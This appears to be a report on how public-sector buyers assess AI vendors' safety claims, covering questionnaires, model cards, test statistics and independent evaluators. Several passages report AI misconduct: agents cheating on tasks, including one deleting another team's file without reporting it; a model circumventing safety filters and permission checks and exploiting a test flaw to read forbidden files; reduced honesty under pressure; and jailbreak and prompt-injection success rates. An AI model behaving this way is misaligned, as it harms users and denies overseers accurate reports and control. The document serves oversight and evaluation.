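Federal agencies have far more staff and money than a city, but their officials report the same shortage. GAO studied 13 AI purchases, made through 44 contracts and agreements between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at five agencies. Officials at all five said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Their agreement is slightly less striking because GAO first picked out the problems that most of the agencies mentioned and then verified that all five had them. GAO also chose its cases for variety and does not claim that they represent federal purchasing as a whole.

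The shortage affected how VA chose a vendor. Officials on its project to automate parts of benefits claims had struggled to write selection criteria. They said they needed technical experts at the award stage to pick the vendors most able to speed up decisions for veterans. They did not tell GAO that they had chosen badly, but without those experts they might not be able to tell.

Experts also matter after the contract award. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency relied on experts to oversee the vendor of a system that flags unusual network activity. The officials had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, and their work on the purchase fell behind.

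Maven, the Pentagon's targeting programme, had the experts, but its early contracts were vague and gave them little control over vendors. Its officials held a two-day meeting of legal, programme and contracting staff about data rights, and afterwards said they needed more training on it. They have since come to rely less on reading vendors' claims. They award small contracts to several companies, test what each delivers and only then commit to a larger purchase.

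People learn to judge by finding out how their earlier judgements turned out, but none of the four agencies whose AI purchases GAO examined required staff to record lessons from them. When VA retired its suicide-prevention system, nobody recorded why it had disappointed, even though the department was making several other AI purchases for the same purpose. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. The agencies have agreed to start collecting lessons, and contracting officers should eventually learn more about vendors from these than from the vendors' marketing.

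### Checklists that need an expert

Many governments respond to the shortage by giving generalists a list of questions. Zick and colleagues examined two such lists, the Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and *AI Procurement in a Box*, a World Economic Forum template that several governments have adapted. They discussed the lists with officials who had seen them in use in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, and concluded that filling in the technical parts takes an AI expert. They compared the lists to a pilot's pre-flight checklist, which helps pilots fly more safely but would not enable a passenger to fly the plane.

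A machine-learning group at Harvard played a devious vendor to see what could go wrong. It looked for ways to comply with the text of the World Economic Forum's list while defeating its purpose, mostly by reading each requirement as narrowly as possible. For instance, a vendor could claim that its algorithm was too complex to explain. An expert would know that simple models often perform just as well and would ask why the vendor hadn't used one. A vendor whose software ranks patients for vaccination could report the age, gender and race of the people in its training data but omit how many had weak immune systems. A procurement official would see that the categories on the form matched her population and move on.

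Zick and colleagues' most instructive example concerns bias. The Canadian directive requires tests for unintended bias in the data, and a vendor might respond by showing that its system is equally accurate for every group. At the benefits agency, Vendor A could report that its assistant answers 95% of eligibility questions correctly in both English and Spanish. It would make 50 mistakes per 1,000 questions in each language. Suppose that in English, ten of those mistakes tell eligible people that they don't qualify, and the other 40 encourage ineligible people to apply. In Spanish, the numbers are reversed. The assistant would then turn away four times as many eligible Spanish speakers as English speakers. An official who compared Vendor A's two accuracy figures, which would be true and identical, would reasonably conclude that there was no bias.

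Zick and colleagues argue that without experts, an assessment may depend on whether the vendor's answer is plausible rather than whether it is satisfactory. Their evidence is suggestive. They don't report how many officials they spoke to, and the Harvard exercise shows that vendors could game a checklist, not that they do. The exercise also didn't include any officials trying to catch the tricks. Some might have noticed that an answer was evasive without knowing what was missing.

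A checklist can still help generalists by showing them where they need an expert, if one is available and they ask. In governments with expert units, officials said it was hard to get agencies to consult those units. The units' staff tried to be approachable and encouraged agencies to come early, which was manageable because agencies were buying only a few AI systems a year. An official in charge of AI purchasing said their office was most often asked whether a system was risky enough to need the checks at all.

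### Nobody has scored the judgements

All this evidence concerns how officials feel about their judgement or what might mislead them. No published study appears to have measured how often officials are right about AI vendors' safety claims. Such a study would be fairly easy to design. A researcher could collect 20 claims about AI assistants, test the assistants to learn which claims were true, and show the claims to 200 contracting officers. She would count both the false claims each officer accepted and the true ones each rejected, because counting only the first would give a perfect score to an officer who rejected everything. If she gave half the officers either a checklist or an hour with an expert, she could see which kind of help worked. The design suits claims that can be tested, such as how often an assistant reveals another person's record. Claims about dangerous capabilities or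 company culture would be harder to include because it is harder to establish whether they are true.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) assessed 39 completed vendor questionnaires as experts would, because procurement staff may lack the knowledge to do so. This suited their purpose, but it doesn't show what those staff would have concluded from the same forms.

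The closest experiments measure what officials want rather than how accurately they judge vendors. *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?* (2023 working paper; later published in a journal as Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues, 2024) reports conjoint experiments with more than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany. In these experiments, people choose between invented options that differ in several respects at once, and their choices reveal how much each feature matters to them. The officials cared most about avoiding a winner that had performed badly before. They also avoided unexpectedly high prices but did not seek out low ones. They reported having a lot of discretion and little to gain or lose personally from the outcome.

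Those results fit Goldman's view that track records are a novice's best evidence. Officials would probably use a record of AI vendors' past failures if they had one, but GAO's findings suggest that agencies have hardly begun to compile it. A frontier vendor may therefore have a clean record only because nobody documented its failures.

König and Weißmüller (2025) ran a similar experiment with 300 German civil servants, who chose whether to let AI take over counselling clients. The civil servants cared most about how well the AI would serve clients, more than about saving effort. This is good news about their motives, but in real purchases the vendor usually tells officials how well the AI will serve people.

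### What ordinary purchasing shows

Economists have measured how much the buyer's competence matters in other purchases, where they can see the results. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) is the study closest to AI, because it covers services and construction, which, like an AI assistant, are hard to specify fully in advance. It uses data on 122,533 US federal contracts from 2010 to 2015, managed by 96 bureaus within federal agencies. The average contract was expected to take 244 days and cost about $532,000, but took 486 days and cost about $892,000.

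Decarolis and colleagues measured competence with an annual survey that asks federal employees to rate the quality of their own unit's work. Employees at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave their units the highest ratings, and those at VA and the Justice Department gave the lowest, yet VA and Justice had smaller delays and cost overruns. This is probably because NASA buys things that are harder to deliver, so comparing the ratings directly with results would be misleading.

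To separate a bureau's competence from the difficulty of its contracts, Decarolis and colleagues looked at what happened after relatively young, well-paid managers and office workers died. They reasoned that a death would disrupt a badly run office that depends on a few individuals, but not a well-run office whose routines survive the loss of one person. These deaths are unrelated to how difficult the contracts are, so if a death lowers a bureau's rating and its contracts then go worse, the fall in competence is a plausible cause.

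By this method, a rise in competence of one standard deviation, a typical difference between bureaus, cut days of delay by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and renegotiations by about half. If every bureau had been as competent as NASA's Glenn Research Center, which is in the top tenth, overruns would have been about $2.6 billion a year lower.

The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size. They are around ten times larger than the effects in a simple comparison, and a standard deviation is only about a tenth of a point on the survey's five-point scale. A sudden death can also delay contracts directly by leaving a post empty, even in a well-run office, in which case the method overstates the effect of competence.

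Decarolis and colleagues also compared employees' answers about skills, incentives and cooperation to find out what makes a bureau competent. They found several signs, though no proof, that cooperation mattered most. They suggest that certifying individual contracting officers is worthwhile but may not be enough. This fits the accounts from the cities, which often had technically able staff who did not hear about a purchase in time.

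Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used a simpler measure of success, the price paid. They studied 16 million purchases of standard goods that Russian public bodies made by electronic auction between 2011 and 2016. Buyers there have to pay the lowest price they can within the rules. The researchers used software to sort the contracts' wording into narrow categories, so they could compare what different buyers paid for the same item. Because officials often changed employers or worked for several at once, the researchers could also see how prices changed when a new buyer took over. A hospital, for example, paid sharply less after a better buyer arrived and more after a worse one did.

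Differences between buyers accounted for 39% of the variation in prices. About half of that came from the individual officials and half from the organisations they bought for. Buyers also explained 24% of the variation in a measure of quality that combined delays, renegotiations, complaints and similar problems. Those who paid less tended to do better on quality too. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would have saved about 12% of what it spent, or $10 billion a year. Best and colleagues think corruption is probably not the main reason for the differences. In an earlier version of their paper, Decarolis and colleagues (2019) cite a study of Italian buyers that attributes 83% of waste to inefficiency and 17% to corruption.

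The buyer probably matters at least as much for AI as for office supplies, but these studies provide limited evidence about AI. Best and colleagues excluded services because they vary too much to compare by price, and government-wide deals have largely settled the prices of frontier models. Buyers in both studies can also learn from the results of their purchases. An official can see that a bridge is late or that a neighboring town paid less for printer paper, and she can do better next time. An office could do well on these measures by delivering a benefits assistant on time and within budget, without learning that the assistant's safeguards are weak.

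The NASA comparison is also a reason not to rank agencies' AI purchases by delays and disputes. An agency that tests its AI assistant thoroughly will find more faults, renegotiate more often and finish later than one that never tests, so it would rank lower.

Another result from Best and colleagues bears on Rebecca's rule. For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic goods in its auctions. If the winner offered foreign goods and another bidder offered local ones, the government paid the winner only 85% of its bid. Under this policy, the least effective quarter of buyers paid about 12% less, and the most effective quarter paid only 0.7% less. The parallel is loose, because the Russian policy worked by drawing local bidders into auctions that weak buyers had made unattractive, whereas a rule against secrecy works by making vendors disclose information. But an agency with few experts can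 reasonably ask how well any purchasing rule works when a nonexpert applies it.

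## What do model cards and vendor questionnaires tell a buyer?

The contracting officer at the benefits agency may have no expert to consult, but she can ask each vendor for a model card, in which the developer describes a model's uses, tests and limits, and for answers to a government questionnaire. She can read both without testing the model herself. But the vendor supplies the contents of each, so they help her only to the extent that the vendor chose to be informative and she can tell a strong answer from a weak one.

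### What a frontier card contains

Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed the model card in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Kuehnert and colleagues group it with other early proposals for standard documents, which were intended to expose the value judgements in a system's design, encourage developers to work responsibly, and help other people understand how the system behaves and what it is suitable for. Most models then did a single job, so a card could be short.

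Developers of frontier models now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for customers it has vetted. About 50 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Another 40 cover capabilities, 30 catastrophic risks, and 27 the model's welfare. Cybersecurity, harmful requests and the model's safety when it acts as an agent take up 45 pages in total. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows a similar plan, with early chapters on whether the model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research.

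Neither company seems to have written for a contracting officer. To follow a finding about covert influence campaigns in Anthropic's summary, she would have to know that a "helpful-only variant" is a version without safeguards, and what the company means by its "Tier 2" threshold. The cards suit other readers better. Anthropic has committed to testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings, so the card is partly proof that it did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews the major cards as they appear, skips much of their content, which he thinks has to be there "in case something goes wrong".

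Reviews of model cards can help an official who would never finish reading the card itself. In a heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about a risk from the model's autonomy. The official can't judge who is right, but she learns that a knowledgeable critic disputes the point, and she can ask the vendor to respond.

Companies also write their own summaries for hurried readers. OpenAI published a short safety overview alongside its card for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. In it, the company describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim is easy to understand, but it compares two OpenAI models, so it doesn't help an official choose between OpenAI and another vendor.

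Even a buyer who understands every page of a model card is reading about a different product from the one on offer. TAIRC, a group that researches AI evaluation and documentation, notes in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* that a reseller may add filters, an integrator may add a search tool, and the agency may supply its own documents and instructions. Each of these can change how the system performs. OMB now requires federal agencies to collect the available cards when they buy language models, but TAIRC therefore recommends a dated record that links the card to the exact service on sale.

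Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, about ten weeks after it published the card for 5.1. TAIRC writes that a set of documents "can become misleading without containing a single false statement". This could happen if Vendor B upgrades its assistant and leaves the old card in the contract file.

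Model cards leave some things out. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site about the June release of Claude Fable 5, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The benefits agency can manage without knowing the architecture, but the training data matter more because they affect whether an assistant understands, for example, claimants who write in a regional dialect.

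### Thirty-nine completed questionnaires

A company that sells a city a tool for checking building permits may have built it on another company's model. That model's card describes only part of the product. To learn about the product, many US state and local governments use the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire with 23 open-ended questions written by the GovAI Coalition. State and local governments formed the coalition in 2023, and it now has more than 600 public-sector members. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the form. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition.

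Kuehnert and colleagues assessed 39 questionnaires, all of them FactSheets, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington. Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation separately gave each form marks from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3, for a substantive answer, then settled their differences by discussion.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top mark on intended use. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, ten got a 2 and only seven got a 3. On evaluation, 22 also got the lowest mark. In 21 of the forms the vendor gave no performance results, though in 18 of those it named a measure such as accuracy. Vendors also said little about how they governed their AI, and some left the space blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

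One vendor wrote that it had trained its product on "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they showed. Another wrote that its training data were "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which would fit almost any AI product. A vendor that sells a chatbot for residents got a 2 for explaining that it used pages its government customers had already published. The maker of a writing assistant got a 3 for saying whose text it used (a random sample from free accounts) and what it did to remove personal details.

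Answers with numbers were not always better. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which an official could not interpret without knowing what the questions were and who marked the answers. No vendors reported results on a publicly available test, so nobody could compare them. Several answered the question about performance with figures on time saved, such as a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time. A manager would want to know that, but it does not measure whether the reports are accurate.

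The coalition's reviewers mostly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge the answers. A contracting officer who downloads a FactSheet from the coalition's registry may still assume that somebody has vetted the answers.

### Why the answers are thin

The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. The vendors gave several reasons for disclosing little, all of which would apply even to a vendor with nothing to hide.

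The coalition puts completed forms in a searchable registry, partly so that governments can find products to buy. Vendors therefore treat the form as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it, and another wanted room to show how its product differed from its competitors'. Some officials encouraged this. A finance specialist in a small city, for example, didn't want to get technical and cared only about how the product would solve the problem.

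Vendors also feared that candid answers could become public, because anyone can use freedom of information laws to request documents that a company sends to a public body. One vendor worried that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands", and another would never put its methods on the form because "that's our edge". Small firms without lawyers worried most. Some vendors couldn't answer anyway, because they had built on a model such as GPT-4 whose developer had never told them what it was trained on.

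An accuracy figure reveals almost nothing about how a product works, so neither trade secrets nor another company's failure to share information explains why so many vendors gave no performance results. A vendor may not have measured its product's accuracy, or its figure may look poor beside a rival's claim. Because the public form also serves as advertising, a vendor that reports 82% accuracy will look worse than one that writes "high accuracy".

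Kuehnert and colleagues think that officials expect too much of the form as an evaluation and underuse it as a way to start a conversation with vendors. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", which is useless as an answer, but an official could follow up by asking about her own use. Another wrote that it handled bias through mandatory human review, and an official could then ask who reviews what. A privacy specialist in a large city described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The city and the vendor could then work on improving the system.

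This is a reasonable case, though the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence that the forms are poor. The researchers scored the answers but did not measure whether follow-up conversations improved them. They recruited through the coalition, where they also volunteered, so they heard mostly from people who already believed in disclosure. A good relationship can also make it harder for an official to turn a vendor down. And an official needs expertise to know which vague answers to pursue, but the form was meant to ease a shortage of that expertise.

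The researchers recommend that the coalition not base its planned quality certification on the forms alone, and that governments add their own audits, pilots and tests. They also suggest that governments share how products performed, which would give officials the track records that Goldman valued. Many officials now fall back on security certificates because no comparable certificates exist for bias or accuracy.

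### Do the big developers disclose more?

The vendors in those interviews had at most 200 employees. Frontier model companies have more staff, more lawyers and more to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no items about what they disclose, from training data sources to policies for users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

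The fall since 2024 is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers rewrote many of the items for 2025 and added new companies, including xAI, which tied for last with the image company Midjourney at 14 points. They also collected the information themselves on six companies that did not submit reports, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Every company faced the new items, so the differences between companies are more informative than the average. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

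A government buyer can use the scores to estimate how much information she will have to request from each company. xAI, which scored lowest, is one of the four companies that received the Pentagon's 2025 awards. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can answer nearly every item and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose by doing so than companies competing to build the most capable model. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers insist on answers, and governments could do the same. The index measures openness rather than model quality, so a company could score well by thoroughly describing a mediocre model.

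Frontier companies publish plenty of test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they mostly leave out the details of their methods that others would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A high score may show only that the model saw the questions during training, and a buyer can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

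Legislators have started to require some of this disclosure. California has enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and companies can sign a code of practice under it. Anthropic says in its card for Fable 5.1 that its compliance framework addresses both regimes. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mainly because they gave more information on matters such as usage policies. However, companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

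Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that compulsory forms with open-ended questions could have the same weakness as voluntary ones. They contrast such forms with a New York City law on hiring software, which specifies the exact measure of bias that an audit must report. Such a rule at least gives officials numbers they can compare.

### Five questions for an untrained reader

Suppose Vendor A tells the benefits agency that its assistant gave no dangerous answer in 1,000 tests. The contracting officer can't rerun the tests, but she can ask five questions about them.

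1. Which version did you test?
2. Which tests did you use?
3. How many were there?
4. Who ran them?
5. Compared with what?

The version tested should match the product in the contract, including any filters and instructions around the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Before OpenAI released the model in November, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One task measured whether they refused to help people evade biological screening. An early variant without the outer filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests was therefore true of one configuration and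 false of another within the same few weeks.

A mismatch between the tested and sold versions can also make a product look worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models the company tested as agents, but those tests left out the extra safeguards that customers get. Developers sometimes confuse their own versions, too. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had labelled Fable as Mythos.

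The buyer can learn what the vendor means by "dangerous" by asking which tests it used. If all 1,000 questions were about opening hours, a clean result is no surprise. For this agency, dangerous answers include a wrong appeal deadline as well as instructions for making a poison. She should also ask whether the vendor adjusted the assistant after seeing the questions. If engineers fixed each failure and ran the same 1,000 again, a clean result shows that they fixed those failures but reveals much less about how the assistant will answer new questions. OpenAI's September amendment to its GPT-6 Astra card bears on the same worry, since it makes clear which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model.

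The number of tests a vendor reports can overstate how much it tested. A vendor that wrote 100 questions in ten wordings each effectively has closer to 100 tests than 1,000, because an assistant that handles one wording will probably handle the others.

A vendor's own staff may be honest and still stop looking for problems once the results are good. An outsider's test is worth more, but TAIRC warns that an independent tester can also choose the wrong measure or an unrepresentative set of questions. The officer should therefore ask about the tester's expertise as well as who paid for the test.

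Finally, she should ask how many ordinary questions the assistant answered correctly in the same tests, because one that replied "please telephone the office" to every question would never give a dangerous answer. She should also ask how often the existing helpline staff give a dangerous answer. If they do so once in 500 calls, an assistant that does so once in 1,000 would be an improvement.

### What 1,000 clean tests can prove

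Suppose the assistant's true rate of dangerous answers is p. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000, it has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. An assistant with a clean test record may therefore still give dangerous answers sometimes.

Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate to be the rate p at which n tests would all pass only 5% of the time. They call this the 95% upper bound. It is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, it is close to 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

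The next table applies the rule to an assistant that answers 200,000 questions a year.

| Clean, independent tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Dangerous answers a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The bound is an upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers, not an estimate of it. Vendor A's assistant may never give a dangerous answer, but the 1,000 tests can't rule out several hundred a year. To support a claim that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the vendor would need about 30,000 tests without a dangerous answer.

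A vendor that reports a failure can offer better evidence than one that reports none. Suppose Vendor B reports one dangerous answer in 10,000 tests. The upper bound for a single failure is about 4.7/n, so Vendor B's bound is 0.047%, roughly a sixth of Vendor A's. If the tests were equally hard, Vendor B's evidence is much better, though most people would prefer Vendor A's record of no failures. An official who rejected Vendor B for admitting a failure would be punishing the vendor that tested more.

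Judging an assistant's answers to 30,000 questions takes much more work than collecting them, so vendors often have another AI model do the marking. Any dangerous answers that model misses weaken the result. If it catches only four in five, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers after 1,000 clean tests rises from 0.3% to almost 0.4%.

The formula holds only if the test questions resemble the ones that claimants will ask. It works poorly for deliberate attacks. Once somebody finds a trick that makes the assistant reveal another person's record, they can repeat it and post it online, and the failure rate then depends on how many people copy it. OpenAI made a similar concession six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

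### Reading one card through the five questions

Suppose Vendor B's assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.1, and the contracting officer opens Anthropic's model card to look for answers to her five questions.

In each section of the card, Anthropic states whether it tested Fable or Mythos, and it used the final versions unless it says otherwise. It ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable. It found that the safety instructions on its own website, claude.ai, improved the model's responses. Vendor B's assistant would have Fable's safeguards but its own instructions, so neither result describes it exactly.

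The card also specifies which tests Anthropic ran and describes the weaknesses of one. On a test of covert influence campaigns, the version without safeguards scored within a range that worried the company. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed so easy that it couldn't separate good models from better ones. None of the section headings concerns public benefits, which is reasonable for a general-purpose card. The eight pages on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, are probably the most relevant to an assistant that will open claimants' attachments.

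The officer would have to read past the summary to find the number of tests, since the summary mainly gives comparisons and a few rates. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the cases the company monitored during internal use. She can ask how many cases Anthropic monitored and how it detected the workarounds, because the rate leaves out any that the monitoring missed.

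Anthropic discloses that it ran most of the evaluations itself. It also used outside testers, including METR, a research organisation that tested how far the model could speed up AI research. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic included the incident in the card and rated it low in severity.

Anthropic mostly compares its models with its own earlier ones. For competitors' models, it generally takes scores from published results or public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself. An official shouldn't read much into a small gap between two companies' scores, because the companies may have tested under different conditions.

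On training data, Anthropic describes "a proprietary mix" of public internet pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also explains how its web crawler works. Under the rubric that Kuehnert and colleagues used, this might earn a 2. Anthropic's card is one of the longest in the industry, but its answer on this point is not very different from those on the FactSheets.

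The card is much better than a typical FactSheet at disclosing bad news. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models, and that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low. The novice Goldman describes can take such admissions seriously.

Two of these admissions matter to the benefits agency, and the officer needs no technical training to see why. The model accepts claims of authority that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Anthropic's Opus 5. On factual questions without reference material, it declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The officer could ask Vendor B what happens when a caller claims to be a caseworker, and whether its assistant will say "I don't know" when it is unsure of a deadline. To check the first answer,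 she could have people falsely claim to be caseworkers 300 times, in different ways. If every attempt failed, the 3/n rule would put the success rate for similar attempts below about 1%.

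## Can independent evaluators do the checking?

One of the contracting officer's five questions was who ran the tests, and she would prefer that an outside evaluator did. To help her, the evaluator must know how to test a frontier model, have enough access to test it properly, and show her the results. In late 2026 several organisations are good at testing, but developers limit their access, and government buyers seldom see more than a summary of the findings.

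### Who tests frontier models, and who pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimated in January that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier models employed perhaps only a few hundred people full time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, had about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff. Most private evaluators specialise. SecureBio focuses on biological risks, and the companies Gray Swan and Haize Labs focus on getting past safeguards.

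A buyer looking for help in the UK would find many companies, but most have probably never tested a frontier model before its release. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people. That count covers any company whose services measure or communicate whether AI systems are trustworthy, and only a small share are independent third parties.

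Donations and payments from AI companies fund most frontier testing. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for examining AI models, reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all in unrestricted donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves, has done no paid evaluations, and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Still, more than a third of its income came from people who work for companies it might evaluate.

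Much larger sums are now coming from the industry. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. As Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture itself, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

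### How far inside the testers get

Most outside evaluators use a frontier model much as a customer does, by sending it questions and studying the answers. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers give evaluators access before release, the evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Some developers have updated a model halfway through a test, which made the earlier results useless, or swapped in a weaker version at busy times without notice. Companies often decline to promise that they won't train on the evaluators' questions, and such training would spoil those questions for later tests.

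Even brief access can be useful. It was SecureBio's testing before release that led OpenAI to fix a weak variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave one evaluator much more access. Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, an article in Ukrainian, that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared them to the inspectors whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes but may redact narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other companies may follow. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), those that signed a White House accord on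 superintelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Readers still have to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it could not discuss.

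The contracting officer could not check METR's reasoning from what remains after the redactions, however much training she had. She would have to base her trust on METR's record and its willingness to describe what was missing. That willingness is some reason to trust METR, because an evaluator that wanted only to please its host would probably not have mentioned the redactions.

For most other evaluations, she would have less information. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. Developers' system cards often describe outside testing in a sentence or two, and Google DeepMind frequently mentions it without naming the testers. Without those names, a buyer can't look into the testers' interests or past work.

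Evaluators also tend to test for things that a benefits agency isn't worried about. When developers share non-public information, most of the resulting tests concern biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, or deception by the model. A responsible government would want to know the results, but they won't show how often the assistant gets an appeal deadline wrong.

### What a public ranking adds

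An evaluator that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill can publish whatever it finds. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing, launched a public record of how frontier models do on 17 of its own safety tests. One of them measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

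The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal's article and a report on the tracker by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
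| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results separate the products more clearly than any vendor questionnaire in the previous section did. All the models took the same test, someone other than the developers scored it, and an official can read the result without knowing any machine learning. Every developer in the table has also sold to the US government or won an award from it, though SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did so under its earlier name, xAI.

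The table also shows why officials shouldn't judge a model by its developer's name. Google's three models range from 8% to 63%, a wider spread than the gap between Google's best model and OpenAI's. A contracting officer who learned only that Vendor B "uses Gemini" would know very little. If the assistant will work through a queue of claims overnight, she would want to know which Gemini model it uses, because an agent that cuts corners might close difficult claims just to empty the queue.

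Small differences in the table mean less than large ones. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A few runs could account for Astra's lead over Sol, but not for the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In the one held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. The officer can compare these rates with Vendor A's claim that its assistant withstands 99 attacks in 100. A 1% success rate for attackers would be lower than the contest's overall rate, although the contestants were probably after different things from someone trying to extract a claimant's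 record. Even a 0.3% rate would not stop a persistent attacker. By the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 clean tests, 1,000 independent attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

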